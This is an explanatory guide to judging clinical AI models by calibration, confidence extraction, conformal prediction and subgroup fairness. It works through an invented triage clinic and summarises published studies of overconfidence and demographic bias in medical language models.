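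Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against treating a low Brier score as proof of good calibration or comparing scores between populations. A model that always predicts the base rate ȳ scores ȳ − ȳ², which is 0.25 when the outcome affects half of patients and 0.09 when it affects a tenth. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions scored 0.167 in a population whose risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, while predictions that were 10 points too high scored 0.064 in a population whose outcomes were easier to predict.

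Results on real clinical notes show that comparing Brier scores across tasks could mislead a buyer. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called BioGPT to predict five outcomes from hospital notes, with an added training step to improve its confidence estimates. Its best Brier score, 0.010, was for discharge within 12 hours, probably because early discharge is rare, but its AUROC for that task was only 0.594. For death within 30 days, the Brier score was worse, at 0.038, but the AUROC was 0.890. Brier scores are more useful for comparisons within a single task. For 30-day mortality, the added step lowered the Brier score from 0.064 to 0.038 but raised the AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.890.

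### Temperature scaling

The easiest way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a temperature, T. Values above 1 make the model less confident. The developer runs the finished model on a fresh set of labelled cases and chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Guo and colleagues popularised the method, which cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on one image classifier. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a statistical test from 1958.

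The method also works without logits if the model returns a probability for every label. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one has the same effect. With T = 1.5, close to the best fit, C's confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.955 and its 0.90 becomes about 0.81. Its ECE drops from 0.041 to about 0.009, as good as A's. A's advantage in ECE is a weak reason to choose A, because adjusting one parameter in C removes it.

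But the correction doesn't change C's answers, so its accuracy is still 94%. With two labels, the order of its confidences also stays the same, so its AUROC is still 0.66. C is still overconfident about its flags, with at least 81% confidence when 72% are right. Platt scaling can shift the logits as well as shrink them, so it could help by moving every probability towards "routine". However, the shift might change some of the answers, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never changes them.

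The set of labelled cases used to fit the temperature, T, must not be too small. If the model gets every case right, the best-fitting T is zero, which would make the model completely certain of every answer. With a set of 20 messages, a model with 94% accuracy has a 29% chance of getting them all right. Mattei and Loureiro suggest not allowing T to go below 1, so that the correction can never add confidence.

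Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight models that answer questions about medical images. All were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points on average, and the larger ones were not reliably better. For questions with fixed answers, when the models stated their confidence in words, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of the mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038 without changing AUROC. ACE fell only to 0.109, so the correction looked more complete with ECE's equal-width bins than with ACE's equal-sized ones.

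Better discrimination needs new information about each case. Byun and colleagues added a signal of whether the answer depended on the image, and AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write imaginary case descriptions for each possible diagnosis and compared them with the real description. On published case reports, the resulting probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.760 for softmax probabilities. Their method also changed the answers, making them far more accurate, so the two AUROCs were measured on different sets of mistakes.

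### Referring uncertain cases to a clinician

Selective prediction means letting a model decide only the cases it is confident about and referring the others to a person. If the invented clinic refers A's 200 less confident messages, the other 800 contain 32 errors, or 4%. If it refers C's 100 less confident messages, the other 900 contain 36 errors, also 4%. C reaches the same error rate with half as many referrals to staff because it makes fewer errors to begin with, even though A has the better AUROC. Referring B's 100 less confident messages leaves 45 errors in 900, or 5%. The clinic would still need to know how many of these errors are missed urgent messages.

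Selective prediction depends on how the confidences are ranked, so correcting them with temperature scaling usually makes little difference to which cases a person sees. The correction does matter if the clinic sets a fixed rule such as "refer anything below 90%".

Split conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. It works as follows:

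1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. Take m labelled cases that the model was not trained on. For each, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose own value of 1 − p is at most q.

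With 99 labelled messages and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A message with probabilities of 0.82 for "urgent" and 0.18 for "routine" gets only the label "urgent". A message with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, and the clinic can refer it to a nurse.

The prediction set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. But the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 90% of a clinic's messages are routine, sets that always contained only "routine" would meet the guarantee while missing every urgent message. The clinic would need a separate threshold for urgent messages to protect against this.

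### A test on English and Arabic medical questions

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026) applied all of these methods to the same answers. It tested two small open-weight models on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, and Jais-adapted-7B, which was adapted for Arabic. Confidence was the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

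| Model and language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | AUROC (right or wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | 0.386 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | 0.486 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | 0.242 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | 0.309 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Before temperature scaling, Qwen was more than 99% confident on 69% of the English questions but got only 66% of those right. Both models had worse Brier scores than uniform guessing. Scaling with a single temperature for each model and language, ranging from 3.4 to 10.9, then removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error.

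After scaling, Jais in Arabic had a lower ECE than Qwen in English, but its confidence was much less useful. In one test split, Jais's confidence on 98% of the Arabic questions fell into two bins averaging 27% and 33%, close to its overall accuracy, which is nearly the same as always stating the base rate. Selective prediction, in which a model answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, reduced Qwen's error rate in English from 43.9% to 9.8%, but reduced Jais's in Arabic only from 69.2% to 54.3%.

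Conformal prediction achieved coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in every setting. But at 90% coverage, after temperature scaling, the prediction sets contained on average 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 89% for Jais in Arabic. Sets of randomly picked options would need to contain 90% of them on average to reach the same coverage. Two-thirds of the Arabic sets from Jais contained every option, so a clinician could not use them to rule any out.

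Qwen's sets were also less reliable in some cases than their average coverage suggests. They included the right answer for only 81% of English microbiology questions and 78% of Arabic surgery questions, although these subjects had just 74 and 128 questions. Sets with a single option, which a user might take as a sign of certainty, contained the right answer only 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic.

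The two groups of questions come from different exams and cover different subjects, so the study can't show that Arabic itself makes calibration worse. The models are also far weaker than current ones, and Mariya ran them in 4-bit precision with one prompt each. Stronger models would probably give smaller sets, but a hospital would have to check this on its own cases.

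## Where a language model's confidence comes from

For an encoder like the invented clinic's candidate A, the confidence is the larger of the two label probabilities from its classification head. B and C are generators, which assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary, so someone has to choose how to get a confidence from those probabilities or from the generated text. Different methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

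### Getting a confidence from a generator

The method that needs the least computation uses a single token. The model receives a list of lettered options and an instruction to reply with one letter. Software then reads the probability that each letter is the first token of the reply and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. One weakness is that models can give a particular letter a higher probability regardless of which option it labels.

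Software can also score the full text of each possible answer. It supplies the label as if the model had generated it and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

s(label) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the label)

Softmax over these sums gives a probability for each label. In an example from *JET* (2026), two answers with likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. These probabilities depend on which answers are listed, so adding a second wording of the same answer changes them.

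Each extra token usually lowers the sum, which puts long labels at a disadvantage, so many developers divide the sum by the number of tokens. Suppose "urgent" has two tokens and a sum of −1.0, and "routine" has three tokens and a sum of −3.0. Summed scoring gives "urgent" a confidence of 88%. The averages are −0.5 and −1.0, which reduce that confidence to 62%. Averaging can also change the answer. If the sums were −2.0 and −2.4, the answer would be "urgent" with summed scoring but "routine" with averaged scoring.

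Another option is to ask the model for its confidence, either as a number or as a phrase such as "very confident" that software converts to a number. The model generates this stated confidence as text, so it may not match the token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question. On average, stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the correct answer.

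Finally, software can run the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero and count how often the most common answer appears. If eight of ten replies are "urgent", the confidence is 80%. This measures consistency, but a model can make the same mistake in all ten replies.

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared all of these methods on five non-medical datasets, including banking queries and film reviews. They also tried showing the model its own answer and reading the probability that it replies "True". These are the averages for nine open-weight models:

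| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC (right or wrong) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 |
| Summed log-likelihood | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Averaged log-likelihood | 72.3% | 0.759 | 0.213 |
| Probability of "True" | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Stated number | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Stated phrase, five levels | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 |

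Stated phrases had the best ECE but were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Methods based on token probabilities separated them best, and are usually the better starting point because temperature scaling can correct confidence that is too high or too low but does little to improve how it ranks answers.

Results on clinical text are similar. Sharma and colleagues compared four confidence measures on published case reports. Option probabilities had the highest average AUROC, at 0.760, followed by stated confidence (0.695), agreement among eight rewordings of the prompt (0.694) and agreement among repeated samples (0.584). Repeated sampling gave the most accurate answers of the four, at 76.7%, but agreement among the samples did little to identify the wrong ones. The sampling temperature was only 0.2, so many samples were probably identical.

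### When the vendor hides token probabilities

Without token probabilities, a clinic can still use the model's stated confidence and the agreement among samples or answers to reworded prompts. It can also approximate the "True" method by asking the model several times whether its answer is true and using the share of "true" replies. This is one of the 27 methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares on medical consultations.

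Proprietary models often don't provide token probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, the interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude ignores requests for them. It also returns one answer per call, so ten samples take ten calls. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support token probabilities, and a user there expects the same of any model in the GPT-5 series. Newer models may differ, so a clinic should check before it plans a test.

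Token probabilities could mislead for a reasoning model like C even if the vendor returned them. Once the model has generated "this patient needs to be seen today", the label is almost certain to be "urgent". That high probability mostly shows that the label follows from the reasoning, which may be wrong.

### Summed and averaged scoring in three Mistral models

Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, tested three checkpoints with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture. The base model had only been pretrained. Instruct had also been trained to follow instructions. BioMistral was an earlier version of Instruct that its developers had trained further on biomedical articles. Each model labelled 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions.

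Rasmussen and Qin first tried single-letter codes for the labels. In five of the nine BioMistral set-ups they could interpret, the model gave every sentence the same label. They switched to scoring the full label names, which have three to five tokens. They used two main prompts, each with five solved examples, and ran every model at three levels of numerical precision.

The table shows ECE for the two adapted models. One prompt put the sentence inside quotation marks and the other left it plain.

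| Prompt and precision | Instruct, summed | Instruct, averaged | BioMistral, summed | BioMistral, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted, 16-bit | 0.270 | 0.041 | 0.117 | 0.259 |
| Quoted, 8-bit | 0.262 | 0.035 | 0.116 | 0.253 |
| Quoted, 4-bit | 0.261 | 0.022 | 0.087 | 0.299 |
| Plain, 16-bit | 0.211 | 0.157 | 0.104 | 0.296 |
| Plain, 8-bit | 0.196 | 0.172 | 0.098 | 0.302 |
| Plain, 4-bit | 0.221 | 0.148 | 0.063 | 0.329 |

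BioMistral had a lower ECE than Instruct in all six rows under summed scoring, but a higher one in all six under averaged scoring. Neither model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood reversed in the same way, so the choice of bins can't explain the result.

A likely explanation is that averaging acts like a high temperature. If every label had four tokens, dividing the sums by four would be the same as temperature scaling with T = 4. Under summed scoring, the best-fitting temperatures were 2.2 to 4.6 for Instruct, close to the range of label lengths, but only 1.25 to 1.67 for BioMistral. Dividing by three to five would therefore correct Instruct's overconfidence and probably make BioMistral underconfident.

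Temperature scaling also removed most of the difference between the models under summed scoring. Rasmussen and Qin fitted the temperatures on 200 sentences, and on another 200 the average ECE was about 0.08 for both models. They did not fit temperatures under averaged scoring, so nobody knows whether the reversal would remain after recalibration.

The study has other limits. Instruct ran without its chat template, the markers that surrounded user messages in its training. An automated search chose the two prompts by scoring candidates on 100 sentences from the test data, and its early scoring code could skip a label's first token. The absolute results are therefore unreliable. The search also used only BioMistral, so the prompts may suit that model better. BioMistral and Instruct differ in more than one part of their training, so the study can't show that either biomedical text or instruction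 tuning caused the gap.

Rasmussen and Qin included an encoder, PubMedBERT, for reference. Its ECE was 0.072 and its accuracy was 82.7%, and calculating its confidence didn't require choosing between summing and averaging. But it was trained on about 176,000 labelled sentences, and they tested it on a different sample with equal numbers of each label, so this is not evidence that encoders are better calibrated.

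The scoring rule may matter even though Cook and Song's average ECEs for summed and averaged scoring differ by only 0.01, because averaging over models can hide a reversal. The mean ECE of BioMistral and Instruct also changes little, from 0.167 to 0.193.

The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models on four general question sets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, then computed the answer's token probability in different contexts. The average probability per token was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence, so the context determined which method looked better on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better method changed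 by more than sampling error could explain. When the models chose from lettered options, the effect was much smaller and the better method by AUROC never changed.

A calibration ranking therefore applies to models paired with a scoring method, not to the models alone. The invented clinic's ECEs of 0.037 for B and 0.041 for C mean little without a description of how it obtained the confidences, and another scoring method could easily reverse such a small gap. The clinic should also keep the same method and prompt once the model is in use. If it sets a 90% referral threshold using summed likelihoods and then switches to stated confidence, it will refer different messages.

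### When information is missing or no option is correct

Letter and label probabilities add up to one over the listed answers, so a high value may only mean that one wrong option scored higher than the others. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested this with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They removed the right option from each question and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they counted as correct.

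| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean stated confidence | Mean option probability | Wrong with at least 80% stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 88.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | not available | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 65.7% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 picked wrong options more often than GPT-4o, but it rarely stated high confidence in them. The LLaMA-3 figures are inconsistent because they show more high-confidence errors than total errors.

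The table also shows that whether Mistral or GPT-4o is more overconfident depends on how confidence is measured. Mistral's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by 76 points, compared with 48 for GPT-4o, but when confidence is measured by option probability, the gap is 42 points for Mistral and 50 for GPT-4o.

A model that rarely chooses "insufficient information" may still have noticed a problem. The question still contained all its clinical facts, so a careful reader might conclude that the information was sufficient but the right answer wasn't listed. Wording has a large effect on such tests. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 avoided the wrong options in over half of the cases when it could reject all the options, but in only 25% when it had to admit uncertainty to avoid them. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) offers "None of the other answers is correct" when the right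 option is missing and "There is not enough information to answer this question" when the context is missing.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also left the options intact and added notes warning that clinical details might be incomplete. Even with the strongest warning, mean stated confidence fell by only one to four points, which they interpret as the models failing to respond to uncertainty. But they had not removed any details, and accuracy hardly changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall. A better test for clinical use would delete a fact that matters, such as how long a patient's chest pain has lasted. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) includes questions that lack essential information.

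### The Spanish residency examination

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four open-weight models, small enough for a hospital to run itself, on 1,552 questions from Spain's exam for specialty training. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the option number. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76% and mean confidence from 91% to 99%, which gave ECEs of 0.21 to 0.29. The models' confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.80.

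The exam awards three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, so leaving a question blank raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is below 25%. Even the 10% of answers in which each model was least confident were right 30% to 45% of the time, so the models gained nothing by abstaining. In a clinic where a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a right answer did good, the threshold for answering would be 91%, and good confidence estimates would matter far more.

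Two of the models, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, differ only in medical tuning. MedGemma's confidence was 4.7 points lower and its ECE was 0.026 lower. A hospital comparing only ECE would prefer MedGemma, even though it was 2.3 points less accurate and its AUROC was essentially the same.

The researchers also checked whether right answers came with sound reasons. They took 108 questions for which physicians had published explanations and asked the models for a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Another language model compared these reasons with the physicians' explanations. Gemma rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason in 13% of its correct answers, MedGemma in 15%, Qwen3-14B in 19% and Qwen3-8B in 38%. For example, MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer as the cause of a patient's newly clubbed fingers, but rejected pulmonary fibrosis, a classic cause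 of clubbing, because it "is not usually associated with digital clubbing".

The models were about as confident in right answers with unsound reasons as in those with sound ones, with differences between −0.4 and +2.0 points, so confidence did not help identify these errors. The rates are uncertain, though, because no physician checked the judging model, which misread at least one double negative and marked three models down as a result. Asking for reasons also lowered accuracy on these questions, from 77% to 62% for Gemma and by four or five points for the other models.

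### Confidence in a free-text note

A model's confidence in the option it chooses doesn't cover the explanation it gives, and a clinical note has no options to choose from. The probability of the whole text is of little use as a measure of confidence. If each token in a 200-token note has a probability of 0.9, the whole note has a probability of less than one in a billion, mainly because the same facts could be worded in many ways. The average probability per token is still 0.9, but it mostly measures how predictable the wording is.

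Confidence makes more sense for a single claim that can be right or wrong, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Software could generate ten versions of the note and count how many contain the claim. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) describes a method that uses token probabilities to compute the log-likelihood of a claim after a prompt for factual text and again after a prompt for non-factual text, then divides the difference by the number of tokens. The resulting score can be negative, so a hospital would need labelled claims to convert it into a probability.

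Scoring the claims in a note can't detect an allergy that the note leaves out. Someone has to compare the note with the patient's record to find it. If the record is incomplete, a grader can check whether the text mentions the gap. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* uses such a criterion for open-ended answers, and accepts a reply that acknowledges the gap, expresses appropriate uncertainty or asks a clarifying question.

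## Subgroup fairness and its competing definitions

Overall accuracy and calibration can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose 20 of the 100 urgent messages in the hypothetical clinic's test come from non-native speakers.

| Model | Missed, non-native speakers (of 20) | Missed, other patients (of 80) | Gap in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fine-tuned encoder) | 5 (25%) | 15 (19%) | 6 points |
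| B (prompted decoder) | 10 (50%) | 35 (44%) | 6 points |
| C (reasoning decoder) | 11 (55%) | 24 (30%) | 25 points |

A and B are equally fair when judged by the gap, and C is much worse. But B misses twice as many urgent messages from non-native speakers as A does, and its gap is small only because it also misses many from other patients. A clinic that chose B over C to narrow the gap would catch one more urgent message from a non-native speaker and 11 fewer from other patients.

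### Six definitions

"Fair" has several precise meanings in this field, and a model can meet one while failing another.

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The share of correct answers is the same in every group |
| Worst-group performance | The result for the group with the worst result is as good as possible |
| Equal selection rates (demographic or statistical parity) | The model flags the same share of each group |
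| Equalized odds | The model flags the same share of each group's urgent messages, and the same share of each group's routine messages |
| Calibration within groups | Among messages rated at 30%, 30% are urgent in every group, and likewise for every other rating |
| Counterfactual invariance | The output stays the same when only the patient's demographic details change |

Equal accuracy across groups, like overall accuracy, doesn't distinguish between types of error. A model could make ten errors per hundred messages in each of two groups, but the errors could all be missed emergencies in one group and all false alarms in the other.

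A clinic can compare groups' selection rates without labelling any messages. But if 20% of one group's messages are urgent and 10% of another's, even a perfect sorter would flag the groups at different rates. Chouldechova (*Fair prediction with disparate impact*, 2017) considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting risk.

Equalized odds requires sensitivity and false positive rates to be equal across subgroups. Many studies check only sensitivity, as in the clinic's table above, and call this weaker condition equal opportunity.

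Calibration within groups means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. It resembles predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive value across groups, but a model can have one without the other. Suppose a model flags every message it scores above 50%, and the flagged messages score 60% in one group and 90% in another. If those scores are accurate, the model is calibrated but lacks predictive parity, because 60% of its flags are correct in the first group and 90% in the second.

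Counterfactual invariance is the only definition here that concerns a single case. Hospital records contain only one version of each case, so researchers write a second version and measure the counterfactual flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes.

### Why the definitions conflict

Let p be the prevalence, here the share of a group's messages that are urgent, and let FNR be the false negative rate, the share of urgent messages that the model misses. In a group with N messages, pN are urgent and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. If PPV is the positive predictive value, the model raises (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for every correct flag. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p)N routine messages gives the false positive rate:

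FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova used this equation to show that if two groups differ in prevalence, an imperfect model with the same PPV in both cannot also have the same two error rates in both. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, and each group sends 1,000 messages:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 100 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 160 |
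| False alarms | 53 | 107 |
| Routine messages | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 5.9% | 13.3% |

Among patients with a routine problem, those in the second group are more than twice as likely as those in the first to get a false alarm. With a good enough model, the clinic could lower the second group's false positive rate to 5.9% while keeping sensitivity at 80%. But then 77% of flags would be correct in the second group and only 60% in the first, which would give nurses a reason to take flags in the first group less seriously.

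The result came from a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists found that among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true of the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, equal predictive value made unequal error rates unavoidable.

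Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They asked for calibration within groups, the same average score for positive cases in each group, and the same average score for negative cases in each group. The core of the argument is short. Call the two averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its prevalence, so

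p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction.

Better models make the conflict smaller. If PPV were 0.95 instead of 0.6 in the example above, the false positive rates would be 0.5% and 1.1%. The proofs don't show that every gap is unavoidable. C's higher miss rate for non-native speakers could mean that it understands their messages less well.

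### Matching the definition to the decision

Since a hospital usually can't meet every definition, it has to decide which inequality would do the most harm. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make this choice for three kinds of prediction. For readmission and sepsis, they prioritize equal miss rates, because a missed patient loses follow-up care or early antibiotics, while a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. For sepsis, they compare miss rates at a fixed alarm rate. False positives matter more when a model predicts death in hospital, because they could lead doctors to discuss end-of-life care too early.

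For the invented clinic, the miss rate is probably the most important measure, and the worst group's miss rate is more informative than the gap between groups. A has the lowest worst-group miss rate, at 25%. The clinic should still compare false positive rates, since nurses may start to ignore flags for a group with many false alarms.

Using a different threshold for each group can equalise error rates. In tests on synthetic data, Roy and colleagues found that this reduced the equalized-odds gap in all 48 runs, whereas recalibrating each group separately gave better calibration but reduced the gap in only 19. But separate thresholds mean that two patients with the same estimated risk can get different decisions because of their group, which a hospital may find hard to defend.

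All definitions that use outcomes depend on correct labels. Roy and colleagues cite a well-known case in which an algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs and gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. The algorithm could have looked fair if it had been checked against costs. Treatment can also distort outcomes. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, note that if a model's high scores lead doctors to treat one group effectively, fewer of those patients will have the predicted event, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk.

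### Changing a patient's sex in emergency cases

Young and Matthews (2026) tested counterfactual invariance in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built 9,368 short case descriptions from the emergency records of a Boston hospital, with real ages, complaints, vital signs and medications, and added invented first names. For all but 22 cases, they wrote a second version that changed only the patient's gender and first name. Five models assigned each version a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). The models did this with four different prompts, for a total of 374,275 evaluations.

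These are the results with the standard prompt. Agreement is a weighted kappa, which is 1 if the model always matches the triage level in the hospital's records and 0 if it does no better than chance. The female-to-male ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did. The calibration gap is the largest difference in hospital admission rates between women and men whom the model put at the same level.

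| Model | Agreement | Flip rate | Female-to-male ratio | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.598 | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.496 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.458 | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.025 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.436 | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.020 |

The flip rate and the ratio measure different things. Nemotron changed its answer in almost half of the pairs, but about as often against men as against women. DeepSeek changed far fewer answers, but it undertriaged the woman in about 8% of all pairs and the man in about 4%. In chest pain cases, it undertriaged the woman 91 times and the man 10 times. Gemini and DeepSeek agreed best with the recorded levels, but they were also the two models that clearly undertriaged women.

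DeepSeek's undertriage of women doesn't show up in its calibration gap, which is tied for the smallest. This is probably partly because moving a net 4% of women down a level only slightly changes the mix of patients at each level, and therefore the admission rate. A hospital that audited only calibration would miss a bias that affects several hundred of the 9,346 pairs. Admission is also a human decision that may be biased.

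Young and Matthews then tried three other prompts. One told the model to ignore demographics, a "blinded" one left out the name, age and gender, and the last asked the model to reason step by step. The table shows the flip rates.

| Model | Standard | Told to ignore demographics | Blinded | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 57.5% |
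| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% |

Blinding nearly eliminated Gemini's flips and halved GPT-4.1-Nano's, but it hardly reduced DeepSeek's and Mistral's, and Nemotron's flip rate rose. This raises doubts about what the flip rates measure. After blinding, the two versions of a case should be almost identical, so most of the remaining flips presumably come from a model answering the same prompt differently each time. DeepSeek's flip rate was the same with and without the demographic details, which suggests that most of its flips were noise.

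The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias, because random flips should go against women and men equally often. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 with blinding. It was 1.57 when only the gender changed and the name stayed the same, and 1.02 when the name changed to another of the same gender. The gender wording therefore seems to affect DeepSeek's answers.

Young and Matthews measured the noise only for Gemini, which changed 2 of 499 answers when they repeated the same prompt. They assumed that noise would stay below 5% for the other models. That limit seems too low, because their later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), cites a study of clinical decisions in which six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their answers when the prompt stayed the same. A buyer should run every case at least twice without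 changes and compare the flip rate with how often answers differ between those identical runs.

Blinding also reduced agreement, slightly for Gemini (from 0.598 to 0.584) and more for DeepSeek (from 0.535 to 0.446) and Nemotron (from 0.436 to 0.208). Removing age, which matters in triage, may explain some of this drop.

Telling a model to ignore demographics did not work reliably. It reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without lowering agreement, but DeepSeek's ratio hardly changed, and the flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano roughly tripled or more.

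Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered agreement for all five and greatly increased flips for four. Gemini put 93% of patients at the most urgent level, and its agreement fell to 0.006. Young and Matthews suggest that listing risk factors one by one led the models to treat each as a reason for more urgency. A result as extreme as Gemini's could also come from software misreading the level in a longer reply, so a clinic that sees one should read some of the replies. These results don't show that a reasoning model such as the clinic's C would be less fair, because *EQUITRIAGE* prompted ordinary models to reason and didn't test models trained to do so.

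### Race, income, housing and sexual orientation

In April 2025 a team led by Mahmud Omar published a larger test, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, in *Nature Medicine*. The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from Mount Sinai, the team's own institution. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

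UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often sent patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation, even when this wasn't clinically necessary. Much of the bias was therefore towards more care, which a test for undertriage alone would miss. Changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o.

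The newer GPT-5 did no better on the same test. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran it on 500 cases in *New Model, Old Risks?*. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups with GPT-4o.

Young and Matthews's audit of pain management had a very different result. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, 56 pain cases with the patient's race and sex either stated or implied by a name. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences in 1,386 comparisons between a patient and a white man with the same case. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and their smaller study of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

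In that audit, the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

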